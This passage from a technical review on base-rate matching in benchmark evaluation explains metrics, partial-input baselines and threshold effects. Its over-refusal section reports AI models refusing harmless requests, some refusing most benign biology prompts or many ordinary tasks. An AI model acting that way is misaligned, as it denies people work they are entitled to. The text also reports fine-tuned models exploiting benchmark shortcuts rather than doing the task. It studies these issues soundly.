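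In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tried a similar experiment on ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of the questions, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The experiment doesn't show how much of the model's performance came from differing base rates and how much from medical knowledge or other clues in the text.

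Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six other benchmarks, and four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Such figures need to be compared with chance. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score about 20%, which is a third of its score with images. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) makes a similar correction for MMStar, a benchmark whose designers had removed questions that models could answer without the image. A group of models was exactly as accurate without the image as with it on 20.2% of the questions, but chance alone would produce this result on 17.0%.

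In other benchmarks, the inputs reveal the label so clearly that even a perfect AUROC is little evidence of the skill being tested. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examines tests of whether a model can recognise that a question about an image has no answer. In two parts of one benchmark, classifiers that used only the text reached AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.00. The designers had made the unanswerable questions by removing options or using standard templates, so the wording revealed which questions were unanswerable. In a third part, the images for unanswerable questions came from different sources than those for answerable ones, and a classifier that used only the image reached an AUROC of 0.84.

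### What a dataset allows and what a model does

A partial-input baseline is a model that sees only part of the input, such as the hypothesis or the text of a question. The main objection to these baselines is that they show only that a dataset allows shortcuts, and a model that sees the full input may still do the task properly. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare models to a human student, who can learn only the artifacts from examples with the relevant text missing but might learn the intended skill from complete examples.

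Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly and pairs that it got wrong. DIIN, the best of three models that saw both sentences, scored 93.4% on the first set and 72.7% on the second. The researchers concluded that such models depend heavily on clues in the hypothesis. But DIIN must have used more than the clues the classifier found, because it was still right on most of the pairs that the classifier got wrong.

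Srikanth and Rudinger tested this directly with RoBERTa, a language model they fine-tuned on full premise-hypothesis pairs. They chose test pairs that a model could label from the hypothesis alone or from simple word patterns, then rewrote each premise to change the correct label without changing the hypothesis. In one pair, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding an ox in a desert, and they changed the setting in the premise from a green field to the Sahara.

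RoBERTa gave the new correct label for about 73% of 300 edited SNLI pairs, compared with 91% accuracy on the ordinary test. If it had relied only on the hypothesis, it would have kept its old answer and been wrong. It did worst when the label changed from neutral to entailment, at 42%. On 300 examples from a related task, it scored about 75%. RoBERTa used the premise in most cases, though the drop from 91% may partly reflect reliance on the hypothesis.

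A poor result from a partial-input baseline can also mislead. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe a dataset with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The two words together determine the label, but neither predicts it alone. A model that sees only one sentence therefore performs at chance, while a model that sees both can get every label right without understanding either. On SNLI, they gave a hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise, such as "camera". Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it correctly labelled 15% of the pairs that had seemed to require reading the premise.

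Changing the input of the model under test avoids both problems. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated this by replacing the premise with one from another, randomly chosen example. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should switch to "neutral". Elazar and colleagues prefer this to deleting the premise, because a model may behave oddly on an incomplete input for reasons that have nothing to do with how it handles complete ones.

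Across ten datasets, how much models relied on only part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. When GPT-3's prompt contained more solved examples, swapping part of the input affected its answers less, while its accuracy on the ordinary test rose. A model's score can therefore rise as it relies more on a shortcut, even if its weights don't change.

The clearest recent evidence about fine-tuning comes from a task in which a language model reads the log of a failed AI agent to find the step that caused the failure. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied 311 logs from an agent that plays text games. The benchmark's creators had inserted one error into each log with a method that left no written reasoning after the faulty step. As a result, the last step with reasoning was the right answer in 310 of the 311 logs. This cue is a position within the input rather than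 a group of inputs, but a model can exploit it in the same way, without examining the error.

Xu and Gao fine-tuned two Qwen models twice each on these logs and tested them on logs from other tasks. All four fine-tuned models scored between 99.7% and 100%, while GPT-4.1, without fine-tuning, scored 58.8%. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error and left the error in place. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points, the fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion parameters lost 98 and 99, and those with 8 billion lost 36 and 31. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model lost only 4.5 points from the same change.

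The larger fine-tuned models were still right on about two thirds of the altered logs, but they may have done this without checking the logs for errors. The faulty steps also had distinctive wording, and a simple classifier that scored each step using only that step's text found the error in all 311 original logs.

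## Which metrics and test sets reveal base-rate matching?

Base-rate matching raises accuracy, so detecting it requires other measurements. Some use only the answers a model has already given, while others require its underlying scores or new test cases.

### Common metrics compared

Two of the usual metrics have not come up yet. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between labels and answers, with "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1. Cohen's kappa compares accuracy with the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each label and each answer occurs:

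kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The table shows the metrics for the d' = 1 model on a test with 20% positives, first with the threshold at the midpoint and then at 1.39, where accuracy is highest.

| Metric | Always "no" | Threshold 0 | Threshold 1.39 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.0% | 69.1% | 81.4% | Which class the errors fall on |
| Recall, positives / negatives | 0% / 100% | 69.1% / 69.1% | 18.8% / 97.0% | Results at any other threshold |
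| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 69.1% | 57.9% | Which class the model favours |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.59 | Which class the model favours |
| MCC | undefined | 0.31 | 0.26 | Whether the model or the test's balance limits the score |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.28 | 0.21 | The same as for MCC |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.76 | Where the threshold is |
| d' and threshold | undefined | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1.39 | Unequal spread of the two classes' scores |

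Moving the threshold raises accuracy by 12.3 points but lowers balanced accuracy, macro-F1, MCC and kappa. Reporting any one of these alongside accuracy would have shown that the gain came with more errors on the rarer class.

But these four metrics don't measure discrimination alone, because fixing a badly placed threshold raises all of them. On the balanced test described earlier, moving the threshold from 1.5 to the midpoint raised balanced accuracy from 56.8% to 69.1% and kappa from 0.14 to 0.38, while AUROC stayed at 0.76. Only AUROC and d' are unaffected by the threshold, and d' only if the equal-variance model holds.

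Balanced accuracy and kappa make it easy to recognise a model that always gives the same answer, because on a two-class test it always scores 50% balanced accuracy and 0 kappa. If it always picks the more common class, its macro-F1 varies from 0.33 on a balanced test to nearly 0.5 when the other class is very rare. A macro-F1 of 0.45 can therefore be better or worse than a constant answer, depending on the test.

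The MCC of a constant answer is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Performance metrics in machine learning* that the software library scikit-learn reports it as 0.

A constant answer also leaves d' undefined, since the formula works only when recall on each class is strictly between 0% and 100%. A common correction adds half a case to each cell of the confusion matrix. With 200 positives and 800 negatives, a model that always answers "no" then gets a d' of 0.42, although its answers contain no information. A small positive d' from nearly constant answers can therefore come from the correction.

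MCC and kappa also depend on the base rate, so comparing them across tests with different base rates can be misleading. Baygin and colleagues hold recall at 80% for positives and 90% for negatives while reducing the share of positives from 50% to 0.1%. Balanced accuracy stays at 85%, but MCC falls from 0.70 to 0.07 and kappa from 0.70 to 0.01, so the model would appear to have almost stopped working.

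*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) recommends using balanced accuracy to choose an LLM judge, a language model that labels other models' outputs. The argument is based on Youden's J, the index Peirce calculated for Finley's forecasts. If a judge has the same recall on each class for two models' outputs, the difference it reports in how often they misbehave is, on average, J times the true difference. A judge with a higher J therefore preserves more of the true difference, and balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as J.

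*Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, argues that balanced accuracy is unsuitable under extreme imbalance because it gives the rare class too much weight. Whether it does depends on the purpose. If missing a rare case is a serious error, giving the rare class half the weight may be right, but the score then depends heavily on very few cases and becomes noisy.

### What the threshold adds to AUROC

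The AUROC measures how well a model could separate the classes, but not how well its current answers do so. Two models with the same AUROC can make opposite errors and need opposite corrections. Cacioli therefore recommends reporting the threshold as well. A model with a low d' needs better training, while one with a high d' and a misplaced threshold only needs its threshold moved.

Cacioli's comparison of two instruction-tuned models shows that this diagnosis can depend on the choice of metric. On trivia questions, Llama-3-8B looked slightly better calibrated than Mistral-7B, with a calibration error of 0.089 against 0.112. But Mistral had the higher unequal-variance d', at 1.97 against 1.39. Cacioli concludes that Mistral was the better discriminator and needed only a new threshold.

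The AUROC gives the opposite ranking, with 0.713 for Mistral and 0.773 for Llama. Mistral's d' also depended on how Cacioli grouped the scores. With equal-sized groups, it was between 1.45 and 1.59, which removes most of its lead. The claim that Mistral needed no improvement in discrimination is therefore weak. On a yes/no benchmark with fixed labels, it is safer to measure discrimination with the AUROC and the position of the threshold with the two recalls.

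### Scores from models that return only text

Many companies give users a model's text but not its probabilities. The simplest substitute is to ask each question several times, with some randomness in the model's word choice, and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) ran each prompt five times to measure how often models refuse questions about biology. Five runs allow six possible scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

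This method fails if the model gives the same answer every time a question is repeated. All the scores are then 0 or 1, and the AUROC, with ties counted as half, equals the balanced accuracy. For the d' = 1 model on the 20% test, the AUROC would be 0.69 with the threshold at the midpoint and 0.58 with the threshold at 1.39, instead of 0.76 for both. So an AUROC based on repeated answers can change when only the threshold has moved. Evaluators should check how many questions get mixed answers before relying on this AUROC.

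One can also ask the model to state a probability, which in principle gives finer scores. But the untuned models Steyvers and colleagues tested mostly stated one of three values, which again produces many ties.

A third method is forced choice, in which the evaluator shows the model one positive and one negative case and asks which is positive. The share of correct choices estimates the AUROC. Showing each pair in both orders prevents a preference for the first or second position from favouring either answer.

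Forced choice can give quite different results from scores on single cases, however. Cacioli also gave his models multiple-choice questions with four options, and the tuned Llama chose correctly 97.5% of the time. Across models and subjects, d' averaged 1.9 higher when calculated from these choices than from the models' confidence in their own answers. When accuracy is near 100%, a tiny change in it produces a large change in d'. Training can also improve performance in one format but not the other, as Steyvers and colleagues found with stated confidence and comparisons between questions. Evaluators should therefore use the same method before and after fine-tuning.

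Tracing the whole ROC curve requires shifting a model's threshold by degrees. Cacioli tried to do this with two system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, asking models to be more or less cautious, but found no graded shift. The cautious prompt made the tuned models decline 8% to 11% of the questions and lowered d' by 0.11 to 0.25. Stating a base rate in the prompt worked better in Laubrock's experiment, where any shift in the threshold was in the right direction.

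### Tests with a different balance

Another way to look for base-rate matching is to test the model on data with a different label balance. The formula for accuracy can be rearranged as:

accuracy = TNR + π · (TPR − TNR)

If TPR and TNR stay fixed, accuracy changes linearly with the base rate π, with slope TPR − TNR. The midpoint threshold makes the two rates equal, so accuracy doesn't change with π. At a threshold of 1.39, the slope is −0.783, so accuracy falls by almost eight percentage points for every ten-point rise in the share of positives.

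| Model | 20% positives | 50% positives | 80% positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| d' = 1, threshold 0 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| d' = 1, threshold 1.39 | 81.4% | 57.9% | 34.4% |
| Always "no" | 80.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% |

The threshold that was best when 20% of cases were positive has an accuracy of 34.4% when 80% are positive, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. It is as accurate as the midpoint threshold when about 36% of cases are positive, and less accurate above that.

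The drop from 81.4% to 34.4% follows from the recalls on the original test. Under pure label shift, where only the class proportions change, one can use those recalls to calculate accuracy at any balance without rerunning the model. Rebalancing the same cases adds only sampling error. It is still useful when researchers publish only accuracy, because accuracy changes linearly with class balance, so accuracies at two different balances determine both recalls.

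Testing on new cases can show whether the recalls themselves stay the same. The model in the earlier example recognises only which of two groups a case belongs to, and 90% of the cases in group A and 10% of those in group B are positive. Its recalls are both 90%, so the line is flat and predicts 90% accuracy at every balance. If a new test reverses the base rates of the two groups, the model gets only 10% right, even though half of all cases are still positive. VQA-CP reveals shortcuts similarly, by changing which answers are common within each type of question.

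If the measured accuracy differs from the line by more than sampling error, at least one recall has changed. The cases within a class may be different, as when X-rays come from another hospital. The model may also be responding to the new class balance, for example because its prompt includes solved examples from the new test. Calculating each class's recall on the new test shows which recalls changed.

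The same formula can expose mistakes in published results. Accuracy has to lie between the two recalls, so Baygin and colleagues can rule out a report of 95% accuracy with recalls of 90% and 92%. A reader can also work out the test's base rate from the three figures, but only if the recalls are far enough apart and the rounding is fine enough. With an accuracy of 0.89 and recalls of 0.80 and 0.90, all rounded to two decimals, the base rate could be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

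### Resampling and sampling error

Suppose a test has 200 positives and 800 negatives, and an evaluator wants 80% positives. The evaluator could keep all the positives and draw 50 negatives at random, or keep everything and repeat each positive 16 times. Both give the same accuracy on average. So does adding 0.8 times the original recall on positives to 0.2 times the original recall on negatives, which discards no data.

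The evaluator has to sample randomly within each class. Keeping only the clearest negatives would make the test easier as well as change its class balance. When the data contain matched pairs, such as vulnerable functions and their patched versions, sampling one member without the other removes the control the pair provided.

Repeating test cases doesn't make an estimate more precise. Baygin and colleagues created a test with 1% positives by including each of 100 negatives 99 times. The AUROC stayed at 0.866, as it should. But only 200 of the 10,000 cases were distinct, so treating them all as independent would greatly understate the uncertainty.

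The standard error of a recall r measured on n independent cases is:

standard error = √(r(1 − r)/n)

For the d' = 1 model with its threshold at 1.39, recall on negatives has a standard error of 0.6 points with all 800 negatives and 2.4 points with only 50. Rare classes also make recall estimates noisy, even without resampling. On a test with 20 positives and 980 negatives, the model with its threshold at the midpoint has an accuracy of 69.1% with a standard error of 1.5 points. Its recall on positives has a standard error of 10.3 points, which gives balanced accuracy a standard error of 5.2 points. Random variation could easily hide a five-point gain in balanced accuracy or produce a false one.

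Such intervals are valid only if the cases are independent. Weidener and colleagues tested each model on 15 clearly harmful prompts, five times each. Seven models refused all 75 times, and the published 95% interval for their refusal rate is 95.1% to 100%. But a model's five answers to the same prompt tend to agree. If they always agreed, the test would contain only 15 independent observations, and the same method would give an interval of 79.6% to 100%. A bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data, can avoid this error if it resamples whole prompts instead of single answers.

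Comparisons before and after fine-tuning are more precise when both models answer the same questions. Baygin and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for accuracy, which uses only the cases that one model got right and the other got wrong. To compare two AUROCs, they recommend DeLong's method, which accounts for both being calculated from the same cases. Both methods still need enough cases of the rarer class, which *Why2Speak* lacked.

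### F1 gains that came from the threshold

*LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (Langseth, Hellton and Hammer, 2026) shows how a shift in the base rate can create an apparent improvement. The researchers asked language models how strongly each variable should affect an outcome, then used the answers to guide logistic regressions fitted on one population and tested on another. Their baseline was the same kind of regression without the language models' advice.

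In two of their datasets, the outcome was noticeably more common in the test population than in the training population. In the diabetes dataset, the models trained on women aged 29 or younger, 21% of whom had the disease, and made predictions for older women, 49.5% of whom had it. In the heart disease dataset, 46% of the training patients, from Cleveland, had the disease, compared with 53% of the test patients, from Hungary and Switzerland.

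With the usual cut-off of 50%, the simplest version of the advice raised F1 by 0.089 on diabetes and 0.048 on heart disease, and all eight gains across the two datasets were statistically significant. Langseth and colleagues then chose a separate cut-off for each model, including the baseline, using only data from the first population. The chosen cut-offs were 25% for diabetes and 33% for heart disease, and none of the eight gains remained significant.

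On diabetes, the new cut-off alone raised the baseline's F1 by 0.166, to 0.724, compared with 0.647 for the model with advice at the usual cut-off. The advice had made that model's predicted probabilities more extreme, which happened to make its answers fit the older population better.

The example also shows why an evaluator should choose the threshold on separate data, since choosing it on the test itself would make the result look better than it would be in use. Baygin and colleagues used five common rules to choose thresholds for a single set of scores. They chose the thresholds on 2,000 cases and tested them on another 2,000, where F1 ranged from 0.515 to 0.738. The threshold with the lowest cost on the first set did not have the lowest cost on the second.

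Langseth and colleagues recommend proper scores such as log loss, which need no cut-off. On heart disease, the advice improved log loss by 11% to 12% on average but hardly changed the AUROC, so it improved the probabilities without improving the ranking. On diabetes, they describe the AUROC as unchanged, but it rose by 1.4% to 1.8% in their repeated runs, and two of these gains were statistically significant.

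Proper scores avoid an arbitrary cut-off, but a model can improve them by learning only the base rate, so an evaluator still needs AUROC or resolution to measure discrimination.

### Tests with only one right answer

In some tests, every case has the same correct answer. The base rate is then 100%, and a model can match it by always giving that answer. Accuracy on such a test is the recall for one class, and AUROC can't be calculated because it compares positives with negatives. The small Qwen model that always answered "YES" scored zero on 503 false conclusions, but it would have scored 100% on a set of valid ones.

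Safety tests often contain only harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. *XSTest* and *OR-Bench*, both from 2024, drew attention to over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. According to Weidener and colleagues, *XSTest* used 250 handwritten safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. *OR-Bench* extended the idea to 80,000 prompts and found that safer models tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

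A test made only of harmless requests has the same weakness in reverse, because a model that never refuses gets a perfect score. *XSTest* also includes unsafe prompts that match the safe ones, so it measures both refusals of safe prompts and compliance with unsafe ones.

Combining both kinds of request into one score makes the result depend on label balance again. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes a different test, also named RefusalBench, with 166 prompts in 32 categories that models often refuse. Models earn credit for complying in 29 categories and for refusing in the other three, which include child exploitation and self-harm. If the prompts are spread evenly across the categories, a model that always complies scores about 91% and one that always refuses scores about 9%. Hermes 4 scored 57.1 when it reasoned first, while GPT-5 scored 11.3. These scores mainly reflect how readily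 the models comply, so they are weak evidence of whether the models refuse the right requests.

Measures of harmful output can have a similar bias. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) places refusals in the lowest category of its harmfulness scale. Claude models refused most often, which contributed to their low harmfulness scores.

### Refusals of harmful and harmless requests

Weidener and colleagues measured both errors in 19 models. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. Each set used the same task with a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a "dual-use" protein, such as a toxin, that could be used for research or a weapon. Another 15 prompts asked openly for help in causing harm. The table gives the refusal rates for some of the models. J is the refusal rate for dual-use prompts minus the rate for harmless ones.

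| Model | Clearly harmful | Dual-use | Harmless | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 87.7% | 57.9% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 76.6% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 17.0% | 3.8% | 0.13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.04 |

Five of these six models are indistinguishable on the clearly harmful prompts alone, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts range from 3.0% to 91.5%. Kimi refused nearly everything, so its perfect score on harmful prompts is almost no evidence that it can recognise harm.

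J also depends on which prompts count as positives. Gemini's J is 0.13 when the positives are the dual-use prompts and 0.92 when they are the clearly harmful ones. It recognised open requests for harm but usually helped with research on dangerous proteins. Whether it was wrong to help is a policy question, since the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research.

Weidener and colleagues interpret the fall in J from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 as a loss of discrimination, but a lower threshold for refusing would also produce it. Under the equal-variance model, lowering the threshold by about 1.2 standard deviations would raise refusals of harmless prompts from 33.3% to 76.6%. Because both versions refused every dual-use prompt, any increase in refusals of harmless prompts would lower J.

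The individual answers support this reading. Among 703 matched runs, the newer model refused in 112 where the older one had not, and the reverse happened only once. If training adds the same amount to every score, answers can change in only one direction. Many changes in both directions would have suggested that the model now ranked the prompts differently or that its answers varied at random. These figures come from the service that users reach, including any filters around the model, so the change may not have come from the model's weights.

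*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 models with downloadable weights refused harmless requests and how often they gave harmful answers. If the models had differed only in their refusal thresholds, those that refused more harmless requests would have given fewer harmful answers. But the correlation between the two error rates was −0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

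On *OR-Bench*, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful ones. Airavata-7B did worse on both, at 40.7% and 11.7%. A difference in refusal thresholds can't explain this, because moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. The result suggests that Airavata was worse at recognising harmful requests. The comparison is imperfect because a model can also avoid an unsafe answer by responding harmlessly instead of refusing, and because the two language models that judged the answers agreed much less about harmful compliance than about refusals.

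Over-refusal rates in newer models depend heavily on which harmless requests are tested. Anthropic reports very low rates for Claude Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks. The model had flagged science questions as concerning biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards on the later Fable 5.1 still block some harmless uses but produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch.

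### Checking a claimed gain from fine-tuning

A gain in accuracy often comes from both a higher d' and a better threshold, and there is no unique way to divide it between them. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's d' from 1 to 1.5 on the test with 20% positives and moves its threshold from the midpoint to the value that maximizes accuracy. Accuracy rises from 69.1% to 84.9%. The untuned model could have reached 81.4% with a better threshold, so the threshold seems to account for about 12 of the nearly 16 points. But if the threshold had stayed at the midpoint, the rise in d' would have added about 8 points, leaving only about 8 for the threshold.

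Crediting the threshold first is the stricter choice, since anyone with access to the scores could have changed it without training the model. The following procedure takes that approach:

1. Run both models on the same cases, with the same prompts and the same rules for reading their answers. Count abstentions and unreadable answers separately, because a model can gain accuracy just by answering more often.

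2. Record the label balance of the training data and the test, and calculate the accuracy of the best constant answer. If the test has only one correct answer, add cases with the opposite answer before going further.

3. Make a confusion matrix for each model. Check whether the proportions of its answers moved towards the label balance, and count how many answers changed in each direction. Changes in only one direction suggest a threshold shift.

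4. Compare the recalls of each class, with intervals based on the number of independent cases. If one recall rose and the other fell, the threshold may have moved. If both rose by more than sampling error, a threshold shift can't be the whole explanation, provided that the models rarely abstained.

5. Compare the AUROCs on the same cases, using logits where possible and repeated answers or forced choice otherwise. If the interval for the difference is wide, a result of "no significant change" doesn't show that discrimination stayed the same.

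6. Choose a new threshold for each model on labelled data that neither the training nor the test uses. Any advantage that the fine-tuned model keeps over the untuned one is the part of the gain that a simple change of threshold doesn't explain.

7. If the AUROC rose, calculate it again within each source, question type or other group that might have its own base rate. Test the model with part of the input replaced, or on matched pairs that differ only in the feature that determines the label.

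8. Collect new cases from another source, with a different balance, and compare the accuracy with the value that the original recalls predict. If the two disagree, check which recall changed.

9. If the budget allows, fine-tune another copy on the same inputs with the labels shuffled. This keeps the label balance but removes the connection between inputs and labels. Any gain that the shuffled copy shares with the real one did not come from learning to tell the cases apart.

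## When should a model use the base rate, and how is it adjusted to a new one?

A gain that comes from the base rate can mean fewer wrong answers, but it isn't evidence of better discrimination. Whether a model should use the base rate depends on which population the rate describes and on what people conclude from the score.

### The case for base rates

Bayes' rule says how evidence should change the probability that a case is positive:

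odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that a case is positive divided by the probability that it is negative. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence in a positive case divided by its probability in a negative one. Before there is any evidence about a particular case, its odds come from the base rate, so the evidence alone doesn't yield a probability.

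*Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* gives the example of a suspected fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. The prior probability of a fracture is 5%, and a CT scan detects 85% of fractures and correctly clears 75% of unbroken wrists. A positive scan raises the probability to only about 15%, because out of 100 such patients the scan flags about 4 with a fracture and 24 without. A surgeon who ignored the base rate and started from 50% would estimate 77%.

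Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, applied this reasoning to psychological tests, arguing that an efficient test must allow more correct decisions than the base rates alone. They complained that researchers almost never reported base rates, so readers couldn't check whether a test met this standard. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they had also noticed that colleagues confused a sign's sensitivity (85% for the CT scan) with the probability that someone who shows the sign has the condition (15%).

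A valid test can fail Meehl and Rosen's standard. Deciding by the scan alone is correct for 75.5% of these patients, while assuming that nobody has a fracture is correct for 95%. With these recalls, the scan is more accurate than both constant answers (always "fracture" and always "no fracture") only if the base rate of fractures is between about 23% and 83%.

A deployed classifier can fail in the same way. Suppose a model has a d' of 2 and a threshold at the midpoint, which suits a balanced benchmark, but only 10% of cases in deployment are positive. It makes about 159 errors per 1,000 cases, more than the 100 it would make by always answering "no". Moving the threshold to the best point for that base rate cuts the errors to 70 without making the model any better at telling positives from negatives. However, the model then misses 54 of the 100 positives instead of 16, so a lower threshold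 may be preferable if misses are worse than false alarms.

### The case against counting it as skill

These arguments support using the base rate of the population a model will serve, which is rarely the benchmark's. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) note in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that developers commonly train vision systems on balanced classes, although real-world classes are seldom balanced. Half of the samples in CWE-Trace are vulnerable because its designers paired each flaw with its repair. In PrimeVul's test set, 2.7% of the samples are vulnerable. A software company can't infer from either figure how much of its own code is vulnerable.

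People also treat a benchmark score as evidence of a skill. If one model leads another only because it has learned that 20% of the answers are "yes", the lead won't carry over to a population with a different share of "yes" answers, and a buyer who relied on it will have chosen badly.

Bayes' rule doesn't settle which base rate to use. Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, criticises a review of the psychological research for giving too little attention to the difference between requiring people to use a base rate as their probability and permitting them to. He adds that the answer depends on how precise the base rate is and on what one knows about the reference class, the population to which one assigns the case. A benchmark question belongs to several reference classes, including the benchmark's items and the questions users will ask, and these can have very different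 base rates.

A model that leans towards "safe" because nearly all the code it sees is safe is using the base rate sensibly. When flaws are rare and the evidence is weak, giving nearly the same answer every time can even be the most accurate policy. However, the resulting accuracy doesn't measure how well the model recognises flaws. The model errs only if it keeps using the benchmark's base rate where a different one applies.

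### Giving every model the same practice

One response is to let every model learn the benchmark's patterns before comparing the models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, don't regard such learning as cheating. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage. The organisers didn't prohibit it, and other athletes took it up.

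Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models (pretrained only) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, adjusting for pretraining compute. Around that time, developers began to report practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K, and compared them again.

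| Test | Gap between newer and older models | Gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The newer models led by a wide margin before the fine-tuning, but none of the gaps that remained afterward is statistically significant. The researchers also deliberately produced a similar gap by fine-tuning the older models, which then led their untuned versions by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After another round of fine-tuning for both groups, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

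The gap between newer and older models depended heavily on question format. ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) normally use cloze evaluation, in which the options have no letters and the model's answer is the option whose text it assigns the highest probability. In that format, newer and older models differed by about one point or less on ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models score higher on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple choice, not necessarily because they know more. The first version of the paper, from 2024, cites small untuned models' strong preference for the letter "A" as an example of the problem.

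In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training data, using up to 50,000 examples. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on an average of 88% of model pairs, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

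### Does equal tuning also equalise thresholds?

Fine-tuning on the same labels should remove many differences in label bias, since it pushes every model's average prediction towards the same balance. But even if tuning gives each model its most accurate threshold, those thresholds can differ, because they depend on the model's ability (d') as well as the base rate. On an unbalanced test, a weaker model should lean further towards the more common answer.

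If every model used its ideal threshold, accuracy on a balanced test would rank the models by discrimination. Under the equal-variance model, d' values of 0, 0.5 and 1 would give accuracies of 50.0%, 59.9% and 69.1%. With 20% positives, the same models would score 80.0%, 80.0% and 81.4%, so the weakest two would be indistinguishable in practice.

Some of Zhang and colleagues' results fit the idea that misplaced thresholds had distorted the original rankings. Their nine language-understanding benchmarks all have two or three fixed labels, so label bias can greatly distort the scores. The average τ between these benchmarks and the question-answering ones rose from 0.37 to 0.76. But agreement also rose sharply for NQ-Open, from 0.23 to 0.74, where the model writes its own answer instead of choosing a label, so unfamiliarity with the expected form of an answer probably mattered as well. Because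 the rankings are based mostly on accuracy, they don't show how much each cause contributed.

Equal tuning can also teach every model the same shortcuts. In MultiNLI, one of the 24 benchmarks, a classifier can predict many labels from the hypothesis alone, so some of the agreement between rankings could reflect how well models learn such cues. But Zhang and colleagues found that the base models' perplexity before fine-tuning, a measure of how poorly they predict ordinary text, predicted the later rankings well (average τ 0.78). The rankings therefore seem to reflect differences that existed before the models saw the training data. For models already tuned to follow instructions, the average τ was only 0.51.

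The method measures a model's potential after adaptation, and Zhang and colleagues recommend direct evaluation for judging whether a model is ready to use as it is. Many benchmarks have no training data, and some companies don't make it easy to fine-tune their models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* reports that one model's accuracy on the mathematics test MATH500 varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset used for fine-tuning.

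That paper's alternative needs only one labelled example. It trains the model with reinforcement learning, first on this example and then on the benchmark's unlabelled questions, where it rewards whichever answer the model gives most often. On four mathematics benchmarks, this nearly eliminated the average lead of specially tuned models over their base models, although models trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. The method looks less suitable for yes/no questions, because a model that leaned towards "yes" would usually answer "yes" most often, and the reward would strengthen that bias.

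### Correcting a probability for a new base rate

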